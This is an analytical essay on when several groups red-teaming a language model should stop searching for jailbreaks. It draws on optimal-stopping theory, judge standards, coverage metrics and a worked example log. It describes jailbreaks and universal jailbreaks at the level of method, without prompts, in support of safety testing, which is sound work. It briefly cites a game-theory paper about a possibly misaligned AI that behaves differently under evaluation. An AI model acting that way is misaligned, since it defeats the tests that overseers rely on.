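# When Several Red-Teaming Groups Should Stop Searching, and Which Jailbreaks Their Stopping Rules Leave Unfound

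## Red-teaming by several groups and the problem of when to stop

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in order to learn how it fails. The name comes from war games in which a "blue team" played the home side and a "red team" played the enemy. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, with the Soviet Union as the enemy, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a real network, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

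The meaning of "red-teaming" has loosened over time. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition doesn't specify who does the testing, how long it lasts, or what counts as a flaw. At a workshop on AI testing held by the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025), participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that no best practices for red-teaming exist yet. Some testers also use the word for safety checks that involve no adversary. This difference matters for deciding when to stop, because an adversarial search for weaknesses has no set end point, unlike a fixed list of test questions. From here on, "campaign" means one organised period of red-teaming on one model, by one or more groups.

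Much of this work looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a transformation in which the attacker rewrites a harmful request, or changes the settings under which the model runs, so that the model complies. A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether the reply counts as a success. The paper also distinguishes a single rewritten request from the method that produces such rewrites. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across most or all of the forbidden requests that the testers try. Someone trying to do real harm will usually have follow-up questions, and a universal jailbreak gets those answered too, whereas an ordinary one may get only a single bad answer.

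### Who the groups are

A large laboratory can draw on several kinds of attacker. Its own red team knows the model and its safeguards from the inside. Contractors are outside specialists paid for an agreed piece of work. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models on the public's behalf. Bounty hunters are outsiders who earn prize money only for what they find. Automated agents are AI systems that write attacks, read the replies and try again.

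Most published work on red-teaming now describes automated methods. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works, of which 190 described automated approaches and 38 described exercises by people. We can infer little from these publication counts about who does the work before a given release. People are still slower and more expensive than automated methods, a complaint from the security trade that Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) repeat in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*.

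Red-teaming groups differ in how much access and time they have. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, all from 2023 or earlier, crowdworkers had short slots and ordinary access to the model. Experts had looser time limits and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. The crowdworkers tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone entirely untested.

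The groups also stop for different reasons. A laboratory's own team has a release date to meet, and a contractor has other clients. A bounty hunter leaves when the next prize seems too far away, and an automated agent halts when its query budget runs out. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, with limits ranging from fixed query budgets to "convergence criteria", which roughly means that the search ends once new attempts stop adding anything. Only the last kind of limit is a stopping rule as the term is used here, meaning a rule fixed in advance for deciding from the results so far whether to continue. A two-week contract ends after two weeks even if the team finds the worst jailbreak of the campaign on the last day.

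### Why the moment to stop is hard to find

Suppose four groups are attacking a laboratory's finished model. They find eleven jailbreaks in the first week, two in the second, and none in the third. The contractor would like to leave. Each further day requires more wages and computing time and delays the release, and finding nothing in the third week looks like a reason to end the campaign.

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET. How much a clean result, one with no failures, shows about a model depends heavily on how rare the remaining failures are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for sets of test prompts such as AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one request in a hundred has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting through 520 independent prompts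 without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. The chance of a clean result rises to 59 percent if the model fails on one request in a thousand. At one in ten thousand it is 95 percent, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low.

Kaur also derives a stopping point from the relative harm of releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. Suppose the first is a hundred times worse, and the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have a feared failure rate or half that rate. If the feared rate is one in a hundred, 915 prompts without a failure are enough to justify release. If it is one in ten thousand, the evaluator needs 92,097. Weighing these harms therefore gives a stopping point in theory, but for rare failures it can require far more prompts than any laboratory has budgeted for.

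Those figures assume that prompts are independent, but red-teamers choose each attempt in light of the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial, so the right unit is the whole campaign. A single skilled campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented rates, a campaign would break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails to break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To use this arithmetic, a laboratory has to know how often its red team succeeds against models that really are unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories publish that rate.

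When several groups search and find nothing, their results are not necessarily independent trials. By Kaur's standard, a repeat is independent only if somebody runs the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the previous run. Real groups often fall short of that because they read the same papers and use the same tools, and the laboratory may give them the same briefing.

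The wording of a briefing can change how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. One AI attacker, using the same method throughout, then followed each of the 45 versions against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to higher success rates than those in between. The simulations did not compare several groups, but we can infer from them that groups working from the same briefing will probably concentrate on the same areas and overlook the same others.

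Groups may also share information on purpose, since one team can finish an attack that another has only half working. But sharing makes their results correlated, so four groups that find nothing provide weaker evidence for stopping than they would if they had worked independently. How much weaker depends on the strength of the correlation, which can't be determined from the number of groups.

### Two theories from economics

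Economists have studied a similar decision, called optimal stopping, since the 1960s. A searcher pays for each further look and has to choose when to settle for the best option found. In the classic models, every look is an independent draw, and the searcher stops on a good result. Urgun and Yariv (2024), in *Contiguous Search*, study a searcher who moves along a line of options in which neighbours resemble each other, such as plots along a vein of ore or successive doses of a drug. This searcher should stop on a bad result, because a find far below the best so far suggests that the next few will also be poor and that any new record is a long way off. Urgun and Yariv prove that the best policy in their model is a drawdown rule, under which the searcher stops when the gap between the best result so far and the current one reaches a fixed size. For example, a prospector whose best plot scored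 9 and whose limit is 4 stops on reaching a plot that scores 5.

The other body of theory, strategic experimentation, deals with several searchers who learn from one another's results. The standard model has gamblers at identical slot machines who don't know whether the machines are worth playing and can all see who wins. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) show that because everyone can use what one player learns, each has a motive to wait and watch the others. But a player may also experiment more now to bring forward what the others will discover later. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) use a simpler machine, on which a win proves that the machine is good, and find that free-riding leads to too little experimentation. In *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain that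 in the symmetric equilibrium of this model, if no win comes, any number of players do no more experimenting in total than one player would have done alone, and they take longer to do it. If red-teaming worked like this, a fifth group would add nothing to the search. Contractors with fixed hours can't hold back in quite that way, so the result should not be applied to them in full, but it is a reason not to measure a campaign by the number of its participants.

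Searchers who learn from one another may also leave together. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2022) models a team searching along the line of correlated options, where each member can quit at will, and derives "exit waves", in which two or more searchers leave at the same moment. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) finds a different kind of wave among players who see one another's departures but not one another's results. In that model, a single exit is bad news for everybody who remains, and others may follow at once. If the contractor wants to go home in week three, the other groups may be about to leave too because they have all seen the same poor results, or they may leave because the contractor did.

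None of these economists was writing about AI models. Urgun and Yariv write about mineral prospecting and clinical trials. Cetemen and colleagues write about product development and joint ventures, and one of their examples is a research partnership between US carmakers and government agencies that lasted from 1993 to 2001. Murto and Välimäki show that their game can model firms deciding whether to invest. Hörner and Skrzypacz call the slot-machine models abstract, with few direct economic applications.

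A red-teaming campaign still resembles the searches these theories describe, since several groups search, their results are correlated, and each can leave when it likes. But searches in December 2026 found no published work that applies either theory to red-teaming. The nearest is *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), which uses game theory to design evaluations. Its game has one evaluator and one possibly misaligned AI that may behave differently under test, with no second red team for the evaluator to learn from or wait for. The drawdown rule is a theorem about a particular kind of random path, so any claim that a red team ought to follow it is an inference by analogy and depends on how closely jailbreaks resemble ore.

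### Coverage, and what a stopping rule has to answer for

Judging a stopping rule requires a measure of what it leaves unfound. Testers usually group successful attacks into failure types, counting attacks as one type if they share a cause or a fix. Coverage is the share of existing failure types that a campaign has found, and the coverage gap is the set of types still unfound when the search ends. If a model has twenty failure types and the groups have found fourteen, coverage is 70 percent and the gap is six types. In practice, the groups know how many types they have found, but nobody knows how many exist, so they have to estimate coverage.

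Two questions remain. Does either theory describe when several red-teaming groups should stop? If the groups follow it, will they leave a coverage gap, and which jailbreaks will be in it? Answering the first question would not settle the second, because the searcher in the drawdown models is rewarded only for the single best find and loses nothing by leaving the others unfound, while a jailbreak left in a model can still be found by the next person who looks.

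## Deciding what the campaign is meant to find

A laboratory can run a campaign to learn the worst thing an attacker could get out of its model, to find as many failure types as possible, or to measure how much effort an attack takes. The goal determines when to stop. A team that finds a catastrophic jailbreak on the first day may already know enough to hold back the release, but it knows very little about what else needs repair.

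### Three goals

If the goal is to find the worst failure, only a campaign's most severe find counts. This goal suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. It needs a severity scale, and Anthropic notes that no agreed one exists. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale combines four measures: capability gain (what the jailbreak adds to public tools and sources), the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation, and discoverability. Discoverability is about attacker effort, so a team looking for the worst failure would do better to record it separately.

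The statistic to watch is the gap in the drawdown rule, measured in severity. Stopping is premature if testers could still have found a worse failure, and the way a laboratory pays them can make them stop too early. In the red-teaming programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), testers were paid once they had extracted half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The paper concedes that they could have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive.

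If the goal is coverage, every new failure type counts, including the mild ones. This helps the engineers who repair the safeguards, since they can only fix what somebody has found. The team should continue while the missing mass, the probability that the next successful attack is of a type not yet seen, remains high. A campaign that stops too early can still look productive, because the total number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many types were found. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran an automated system against an open-weight model and found 47 vulnerabilities across six threat categories. When they dropped the requirement to cover all the categories, the system still found 44, but in only two of the six.

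A campaign that measures effort records the time or money spent before the first success, usually the first universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so the existence of one did not distinguish the systems, but the effort required did. For biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as long to break one of two models released six months apart as they needed for the other.

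The effort a jailbreak takes helps determine whether safeguards will deter attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who draws a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many harmful requests that person got answered after a given time. The developer combines the curves with estimates of how long novices would persist, and does not release the model if the resulting risk is above a threshold.

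Until the team has its first success, it can only state a lower bound on the effort needed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound in dollars for models on which they found no universal jailbreak. A team can use the same statistics to state a bound in time. Suppose the chance of success is the same every day and the average time to a success is m days. The probability of T days without success is then e^(−T/m), which is below 5 percent when m is less than about T/3. After thirty days without success, a team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the average is at least ten days. Stopping after only ten days would be too early to support that claim. The constant chance is a simplification, since red-teamers learn as they go.

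### What counts as a successful attack

Under any of these goals, the results depend on the judge's standard. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same replies. On 520 replies from one Llama 3 model, the strictest judge counted 1.9 percent as successful attacks and the most generous counted 7.7 percent. A human annotator counted 5.0 percent.

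The two judges also disagreed about which kinds of failure the model had. The strict one missed 16 of the annotator's 26 successes, nearly all of them misinformation such as fake news. The generous one accepted as successes 34 replies that the annotator had rejected, and 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A campaign that used the strict judge could have missed most of the misinformation that its own testers had found.

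An attack's measured success depends partly on whether the judge checks only if the model refused or checks if the reply could do harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured one published attack both ways. It succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to a check for refusal phrases, but in 2.7 percent according to a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the reply was. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 replies only restated the request without answering it.

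Some definitions are stricter. Timm and colleagues told their human labellers to count a reply only if it gave usable guidance, stayed on the attacker's original goal, and, for technical requests, was specific enough for an expert to check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) requires at least half the score that a model without safeguards would get. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) requires a reply at least as harmful as a baseline reply to the original request, so an attacker can't succeed by rewriting the request into something harmless.

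The right pass mark depends on the goal. A pass mark at half the detail works poorly for finding the worst failure, because a half-useful answer and a complete one both pass. A low pass mark is often better for coverage, since even a partial failure gives engineers something to fix. Measuring effort requires a pass mark that a real attacker would care about. Timm and colleagues, for instance, call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in some area of harm.

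Judging errors also affect the decision to stop. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used counted only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes. With a judge like that, a week with no recorded successes may still have had some. Using one judge for every group does not fully solve the problem because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the same judge can make more mistakes on one kind of attack than on another. A group whose attacks produce garbled replies may get credit for successes it never had.

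Testers should also log how many tries each success took. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, it works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack with a 1 percent chance per try has about a 60 percent chance of working within 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to an older Llama model 100 times each, without using a jailbreak. By the stricter judge's count, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

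### Published measures of coverage and diversity

The published formulas for coverage measure something different from the share of existing failure types that a campaign has found. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, define it over P categories of forbidden content and L languages:

Coverage = (1/PL) Σₚ Σₗ 1[xₚₗ > N]

Here xₚₗ is the number of unique successful prompts that the attacker finds for category p in language l within a fixed budget, and the bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds N and 0 otherwise. A prompt is unique if its similarity in wording to every earlier success is below one third. With the paper's budget of 10,000 prompts and N = 1,000, a category counts as covered only if more than a tenth of the prompts are distinct successes. A category with 900 distinct jailbreaks adds nothing to the score. The score makes sense for comparing how easily models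 fail, but a team can't use it to tell whether it has missed something rare.

Wei and colleagues set the bar much lower. For k threat categories, their score is

C = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[maxₚ Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ]

where Vⱼ(p) is the detector's score for prompt p in category j and τⱼ is a threshold. One strong enough hit covers a category. A full score of six out of six means that the team found something everywhere it looked, and it may still have missed most of the failure types within each category.

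Diversity is closer to a count of types. Hu and colleagues take up to 1,000 successful prompts for each category and language, count the distinct topics nₚₗ among them, and average:

Diversity = (1/PL) Σₚ Σₗ nₚₗ

In their English-only experiments, higher coverage could come with lower diversity. One trained version of their attacker covered 13 of 14 categories with an average of 182 topics, while a version trained on less repetitive examples covered 12 categories with 346 topics. They suggest favouring coverage to discover risks and diversity to collect training data for safeguards.

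Wei and colleagues report five metrics besides their coverage score: unique vulnerabilities found per unit of time, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty. Their severity score is a weighted average of four ratings from 1 to 10, with 40 percent of the weight on potential impact and 20 percent each on breadth, novelty and reproducibility. This weighting is risky for a team that wants to find the worst failure. A jailbreak rated 9 for impact, 3 for breadth, 2 for novelty and 4 for reproducibility scores only 5.4. Another, rated 5, 8, 9 and 9, scores 7.2 and passes their high-severity threshold of 7, although it would do much less harm.

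### Grouping successes into failure types

The categories of forbidden content exist before the campaign starts, so everyone knows how many there are. Testers form failure types by grouping the successful attacks they find, and they could group the same attacks into ten types or two hundred.

Software testers know this problem well. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests AI agents that look for security flaws in mobile apps. The agents triggered flaws in 77 test configurations, but only 19 of the flaws were distinct. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026), which deals with automated bug-hunting, groups crash reports by root cause because grouping them by how the crash looks can greatly overcount or undercount the bugs. One author sorted the reports and another checked the result. Jailbreaks are harder to sort by root cause, since an unwanted reply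 rarely comes with an error message that points to the faulty component.

When prompts are grouped automatically, the number of groups depends on a setting that someone has to choose. Hu and colleagues count topics with a clustering program that has a distance parameter. At large values the program tends to put all the prompts into one cluster, and at small values it tends to give each prompt its own. Their diversity-trained attacker scored higher at every value they tried, so the measure is good enough for ranking two attackers, but a stopping rule relies on the count itself, which changes with the parameter.

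*Jailbreak-Zero* does not test how this affects an estimate of the types still unfound, but a related task offers some evidence. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short pieces of prompt text that change how a model performs, 180 for each of five benchmarks. They treated each distinct piece as a species and estimated novelty, the chance that the next piece would be new, as the share of pieces that appeared exactly once. When two pieces needed a word overlap of at least one half to count as the same, nearly every piece was its own species and novelty stayed near 1. Lowering the threshold to one quarter gave finite estimates of the total number of species, from about 191 to about 550 depending on the benchmark.

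A red team would do the same calculation to estimate its missing mass, though these were not jailbreaks. If the team groups jailbreaks finely enough, the estimate will never fall low enough for it to stop searching.

Timm and colleagues count successful attacks without dividing them into types. They build attacks from a catalogue of 67 techniques, measure how much any two successful attacks overlap, and discount the total for that overlap. For n equally effective attacks with the same overlap r between every pair, their formula simplifies to n / (1 + (n − 1)r), so ten attacks with an overlap of one half count as about 1.8. The method requires a list of the techniques in each attack, which is easy to get for attacks assembled by a program but much harder for ones a person improvised.

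For a coverage campaign, it is probably most useful to group attacks by the fix that blocks them, because the findings are meant to guide repairs. This grouping can also be tested, because two attacks belong to different types if a repair blocks one and leaves the other working.

### One log, three answers

Suppose four groups work separately on a model for twelve days and produce this log. Severity runs from 0 to 10, and attacks with the same letter share a fix.

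| Find | Day | Severity | Universal? | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | no | A |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | no | A |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | no | B |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | yes | C |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | no | C |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | yes | D |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | no | D |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | yes | D |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | no | E |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | no | F |
| 11 | 11 | 3 | no | A |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | no | G |

If the laboratory wants to know how much effort an attack takes, these groups can stop on day 4, when the first universal jailbreak appears after 16 team-days of work. Suppose the laboratory had hoped that finding one would take at least 30 team-days on average. Under the constant-chance assumption, a model that averages exactly 30 would still break within 16 about 41 percent of the time, so a single result is weak evidence about the average. More days from the same groups won't help much, because they already have a working jailbreak.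 The laboratory should repair the model and restart the count with people who haven't seen the attack. If no universal jailbreak had turned up, the groups would have needed about 90 team-days, or 22 and a half days for the four of them, to support the claim that the average is at least 30.

If the goal is to find the worst failure, stopping on day 4 would be a bad mistake, because the groups find the most severe jailbreak on day 6. The next three finds have severities of 7, 7 and 4. Under a drawdown rule with a limit of 5, the groups stop on day 9 and lose nothing, since no later find scores above 3.

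Twelve days are not enough if the goal is coverage. The groups have found seven failure types, and four of them (B, E, F and G) have appeared only once. The estimated missing mass is 4/12, so about one success in three should still be a new type. At the end of day 8 the same estimate was one in eight, but three of the next four finds were new types. Groups that left on day 9 under the drawdown rule would have missed F and G, and the engineers would not have known to fix them.

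The coverage estimate also depends on how the groups classify jailbreaks. If they treat every difference in wording as a new type, they have twelve types, an estimated missing mass of 1 and no reason ever to stop. If they instead classify jailbreaks by which safeguard failed, and A, E, F and G all got past a filter while B, C and D got past the model's own training, they have two types and have seen both twice by day 4. The estimate is then zero, and the groups stop two days before the worst jailbreak in the log. A team that chooses its classification after seeing the results can justify almost any stopping date.

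## When one team should stop under the drawdown rule

A team using a drawdown rule needs to know how far its results may fall below the best so far before it stops. In Urgun and Yariv's model, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, this limit depends on how much results vary from one option to the next and on the cost of continuing to search. The model has a single searcher who moves along an ordered line of options, called the search path.

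### The model

Let X be the value of the option that the team is examining now, and M the highest value it has found so far. Both start at zero. As the team moves along the path, X changes according to

dX = σ dB

where B is standard Brownian motion, the usual mathematical model of a continuous random walk. The change in X over t days has an average of zero and a variance of σ²t, whatever happened before. This is what makes neighbouring options resemble each other.

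Each day of searching subtracts c from the team's payoff, in the same units as X. When the team stops, it keeps its best find from any day, so its payoff after t days is M − ct. If it could keep only its current option, it would do best not to search at all, because X doesn't rise on average and each day subtracts c.

For example, suppose X is a severity score and σ is 2, so X typically changes by about 2 points in a day. Suppose also that the laboratory would give up half a point of severity to save a day of searching, so c is 0.5.

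### Deriving the limit

Let V(M, X) be the team's expected payoff from now on under the best policy, excluding costs already incurred. Urgun and Yariv (2022) derive the limit from four conditions on V in the appendix to *Retrospective Search*, an earlier version of the paper.

While it is worth continuing, V satisfies

½σ²V_XX = c

where V_XX is the second derivative of V with respect to X. Since X is equally likely to rise or fall, the team gains from moving only if V is curved, so that a rise adds more to V than an equal fall takes away. V does curve this way because the team can always quit and keep M. Over a short time dt the expected gain from this curvature is ½σ²V_XX dt and the cost is c dt, and under the best policy the two are equal.

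Let g be the value of X at which the team stops. At that point V = M, because the team takes its best find. V_X, the slope of V with respect to X, must also be zero there, because otherwise the team could do better by stopping slightly earlier or later.

The remaining condition is that V_M, the slope of V with respect to M, must be zero when the team is at its record (X = M). A Brownian path at its maximum moves so erratically that M rises by an amount proportional to √dt over a short time dt. For very small dt, this rise is far larger than dt, so a nonzero slope would produce a gain or loss too large for the search cost to balance.

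The conditions on V_XX, V and V_X together give

V(M, X) = M + (c/σ²)(X − g)²

Differentiating with respect to M, and then setting X = M, turns the condition at the record into

1 − (2c/σ²)(M − g) g′(M) = 0

A team with a best find of 9 and a current result of 5 faces the same choice as one with a best find of 6 and a current result of 2, since each gains only by improving on its own best. The gap M − g must therefore be the same for every M. If d is that gap, then g′(M) = 1 and

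d = σ²/(2c)

In the example, d is 4/(2 × 0.5) = 4, so the team should stop when its current result is 4 points below its best.

Urgun and Yariv also calculate that the average best find is d and the average search takes d²/σ² days. In the example, that means an average best find of 4 and an average search of four days. Searching for four days subtracts 2 points, so the average payoff is 2. These averages also provide a check on the derivation, because a team with any fixed limit d has an average payoff of d − cd²/σ², which is highest at d = σ²/(2c).

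Individual searches vary a lot around these averages. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that a search has about a Δ/d chance of ending while the searcher's record rises by a small amount Δ. The best find therefore exceeds m with probability e^(−m/d). About 39 percent of searches end with a best find less than half the average.

Most of this mathematics is older than its use in economics. Jacques Azéma and Marc Yor studied rules that stop a Brownian path when it falls to a level that depends on its maximum so far. According to *The Skorokhod embedding problem and its offspring*, the constant drawdown rule is a special case, and Dubins, Shepp and Shiryaev introduced a method for problems of this kind. Goran Peskir later gave a general principle for choosing among the many boundaries that satisfy the equation for g, which is to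 take the highest one that always stays below the maximum. Obłój's *The maximality principle revisited* connects this principle to other work on the problem. Here, a gap that starts above σ²/(2c) grows without limit as M rises and one that starts below it shrinks to zero, so the principle selects the constant gap. *On the applicability of the maximality principle in optimal stopping* (2025) warns that the boundary chosen this way isn't always the best one and that mathematicians have to check it in each new problem.

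In the full model the searcher also chooses the speed σ², and faster search costs more per day. If a find next month is worth as much as the same find today, the best speed is constant and minimises the cost per unit of path, c(σ)/σ². If later finds are worth less, Urgun and Yariv report that the drawdown limit is smaller and the best speed is U-shaped, with the searcher moving fastest near a new record and just before giving up.

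The result on speed may be wrong. In the discounted equation in *Retrospective Search*, the best speed satisfies ½σc′(σ) − c(σ) = rV, where r is the discount rate. V is lowest at the stopping point and highest at the record. With cost curves like the exponential one in the paper's example, the best speed should rise all the way from the stopping point to the record, without a second peak near the end. A campaign of a few weeks involves almost no discounting, so a red team can use the simpler version without it.

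### Why a bad result ends the search

Urgun and Yariv (2020), in *Constrained Retrospective Search*, compare the correlated path with the independent draws of the classic search models. With independent draws, the searcher accepts the first result above a threshold S, where

c = ∫ (x − S) φ(x) dx, taken over all x above S

and φ is the normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average amount by which one more draw would improve on S. If σ is 2 and each draw costs 0.5, S is about 0.7, and about 37 percent of draws are good enough. A bad draw is no reason to stop, since the next one is just as likely to be good as before.

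On a correlated path, the current result is the best forecast of the next one. If a team is z points below its record and its drawdown limit is d points, it has a 1 − z/d chance of setting a new record before it reaches the limit. With a limit of 4, that is 75 percent for a team 1 point below its record and 25 percent for a team 3 points below. According to Urgun and Yariv, some clinical trials that look for the best dose of a drug follow a similar policy, limiting the testing of higher doses when one dose shows a poor balance of benefit and toxicity.

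A path like this will eventually reach any target above its starting point, but the average time it takes is infinite. A searcher who keeps going until the path reaches a fixed target therefore does worse on average than one who never starts.

A fixed deadline also does worse than the drawdown rule. Urgun and Yariv show that the best deadline is σ²/(2πc²) and that it gives 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the drawdown rule's average payoff. In the example, the team would work for about two and a half days and have an average payoff of 1.27 instead of 2. If the laboratory instead bought exactly four days of work, the average length of a search under the drawdown rule, the average best find would be 3.2 instead of 4. The drawdown rule takes the same time on average but puts more of it into searches that are going well, which a fixed-length contract, such as two weeks of red-teaming, can't do.

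### How well red-teaming fits the model

Urgun and Yariv can point to evidence that this kind of correlation helps explain how firms explore for oil. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence for jailbreaks, so we have to judge how well the idea fits them from how red-teamers work.

The assumption of small steps fits red-teaming badly, because a refusal scores zero and a modest change to the prompt can sometimes turn it into a complete answer. Taken literally, a limit of 4 would require a team that had just found a jailbreak of severity 6 to stop at the next refusal. Most attempts fail, so most campaigns would end within minutes of their first serious jailbreak. A team can avoid this by comparing the best results from successive days or batches, but the underlying scores still jump.

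Urgun and Yariv leave sudden breakthroughs for later work, but the derivation above extends easily to a simple case. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, and that each raises both the current result and the best one by G points. A day of searching then brings an expected gain of λG, which the team can subtract from its cost:

d = σ²/(2(c − λG))

If a breakthrough is worth 5 points and has a 5 percent chance of arriving each day, the limit in the example doubles from 4 to 8. If the chance is 10 percent or more, the expected gain covers the whole cost, and the team should keep searching at any drawdown. When breakthroughs matter this much, the decision depends mainly on how likely the team thinks another one is, and the team may learn little about that from a fall in its recent scores.

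The model also assumes no drift, meaning that results neither improve nor worsen on average as the search goes on. Red-teamers learn from earlier attempts, so their results may drift upwards. Howes and colleagues study searchers who believe in an upward drift of μ per day. When a searcher's rank among competitors no longer matters, their formula for the limit is

d = σ² ln(c/(c − μ))/(2μ)

A drift of 0.25 points per day would raise the limit in the example from 4 to about 5.5. As the drift approaches the daily cost of 0.5, the limit grows without bound.

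In their model, however, overconfident searchers believe in a drift that does not exist. They find more because they give up later, but they also spend more time searching. In the example, a team that wrongly believed in a drift of 0.25 would raise its average best find to 5.5, but its payoff would fall from 2 to about 1.7. A laboratory that badly wants to find the worst jailbreak might still prefer to hire an overconfident team.

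Even when a campaign seeks only the worst failure, the model fits only if each extra point of severity is worth the same. On a scale that ends at 10, a team with a find of 9 can gain at most one more point, so it should be quicker to stop than a team with a find of 3. Urgun and Yariv (2023), in *Supplementary Materials for “Contiguous Search”*, work out a related case where each improvement is worth less than the last. The drawdown limit then shrinks as the best find rises, and above a certain level the searcher stops at once. If the harm from a jailbreak rises more steeply than its score, the limit should instead grow as the team finds worse failures.

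A mistake by the judge can end the search too early. Suppose a team's highest score for a real jailbreak is 6, but the judge gives a garbled reply a 9. With a limit of 4, the team stops when its results fall to 5 instead of 2. A judge that misses real successes can also end the search early, because it makes the current results look worse than they are. Before applying the rule, a team should therefore have a person check both its highest score and the low scores that would end the search.

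### Costs and cheap attempts

To calculate d, the laboratory has to express the cost of a day's work in severity points. Few laboratories are likely to have done this, but any limit they choose implies such a cost. In the twelve-day log from the previous section, the squared changes between successive finds add up to 27 over eleven days, or about 2.5 per day. If that is σ², the limit of 5 is right only if a day of work by all four groups costs about a quarter of a severity point. With only eleven changes, the estimate of σ² could easily be wrong by 40 percent, and d would be wrong by the same proportion.

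The people searching may also face different costs from the laboratory. Urgun and Yariv consider a searcher who receives a share α of the value of the best find and a wage w for each unit of time. At a given speed, the searcher's limit is

d = ασ²/(2(c − w))

In the example, a bounty hunter who pays all the costs and earns a quarter of what a find is worth to the laboratory would have a limit of 1 instead of 4. A wage that covers three quarters of the daily cost would bring the limit back to 4, and one that covers the whole cost would leave the hunter no reason to stop.

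Automating attempts can make searching much cheaper. Halving the daily cost c doubles the limit and makes the average search four times as long, so average total spending doubles. In the example, the limit exceeds 10 once a day costs less than 0.2 points. A drop that large is impossible on a severity scale from 0 to 10, so the team would keep going until it ran out of options or money.

Cheap attempts have this effect only if they try something new. The limit depends on the ratio of σ² to c, and ten thousand rewordings of the same request that all get the same refusal add almost nothing to σ². Automation also doesn't reduce the cost of delaying the release, which may be the larger part of c for a commercial model.

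### Choosing where to look next

The assumption of a single ordered path is probably the hardest to defend. A red-teamer whose attack is going badly can switch to a different one, but the searcher in the model can only take the next option on the path or stop.

Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026), in *Space Exploration*, studied how people search when they can choose where to look. Their 2,497 online participants each completed 25 tasks. In each task, they saw a row of 100 positions, each hiding a prize of up to one dollar, and paid 5 cents for every prize they revealed. They could stop at any time and keep the best prize they had revealed, minus the fees. The experimenters told some participants that neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents, and told others that the limit was 5 cents.

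Nobody can calculate the full best strategy for this task, but Malladi and colleagues prove that a rational searcher never looks where the prize can't match the best one found so far. For example, suppose neighbouring prizes differ by at most 10 cents, and positions 40 and 50 hold 30 and 40 cents. No prize between them can be above 80 cents, so a searcher who already has 85 cents should look elsewhere. Across the treatments with correlated prizes, 96.3 percent of participants' choices followed this principle.

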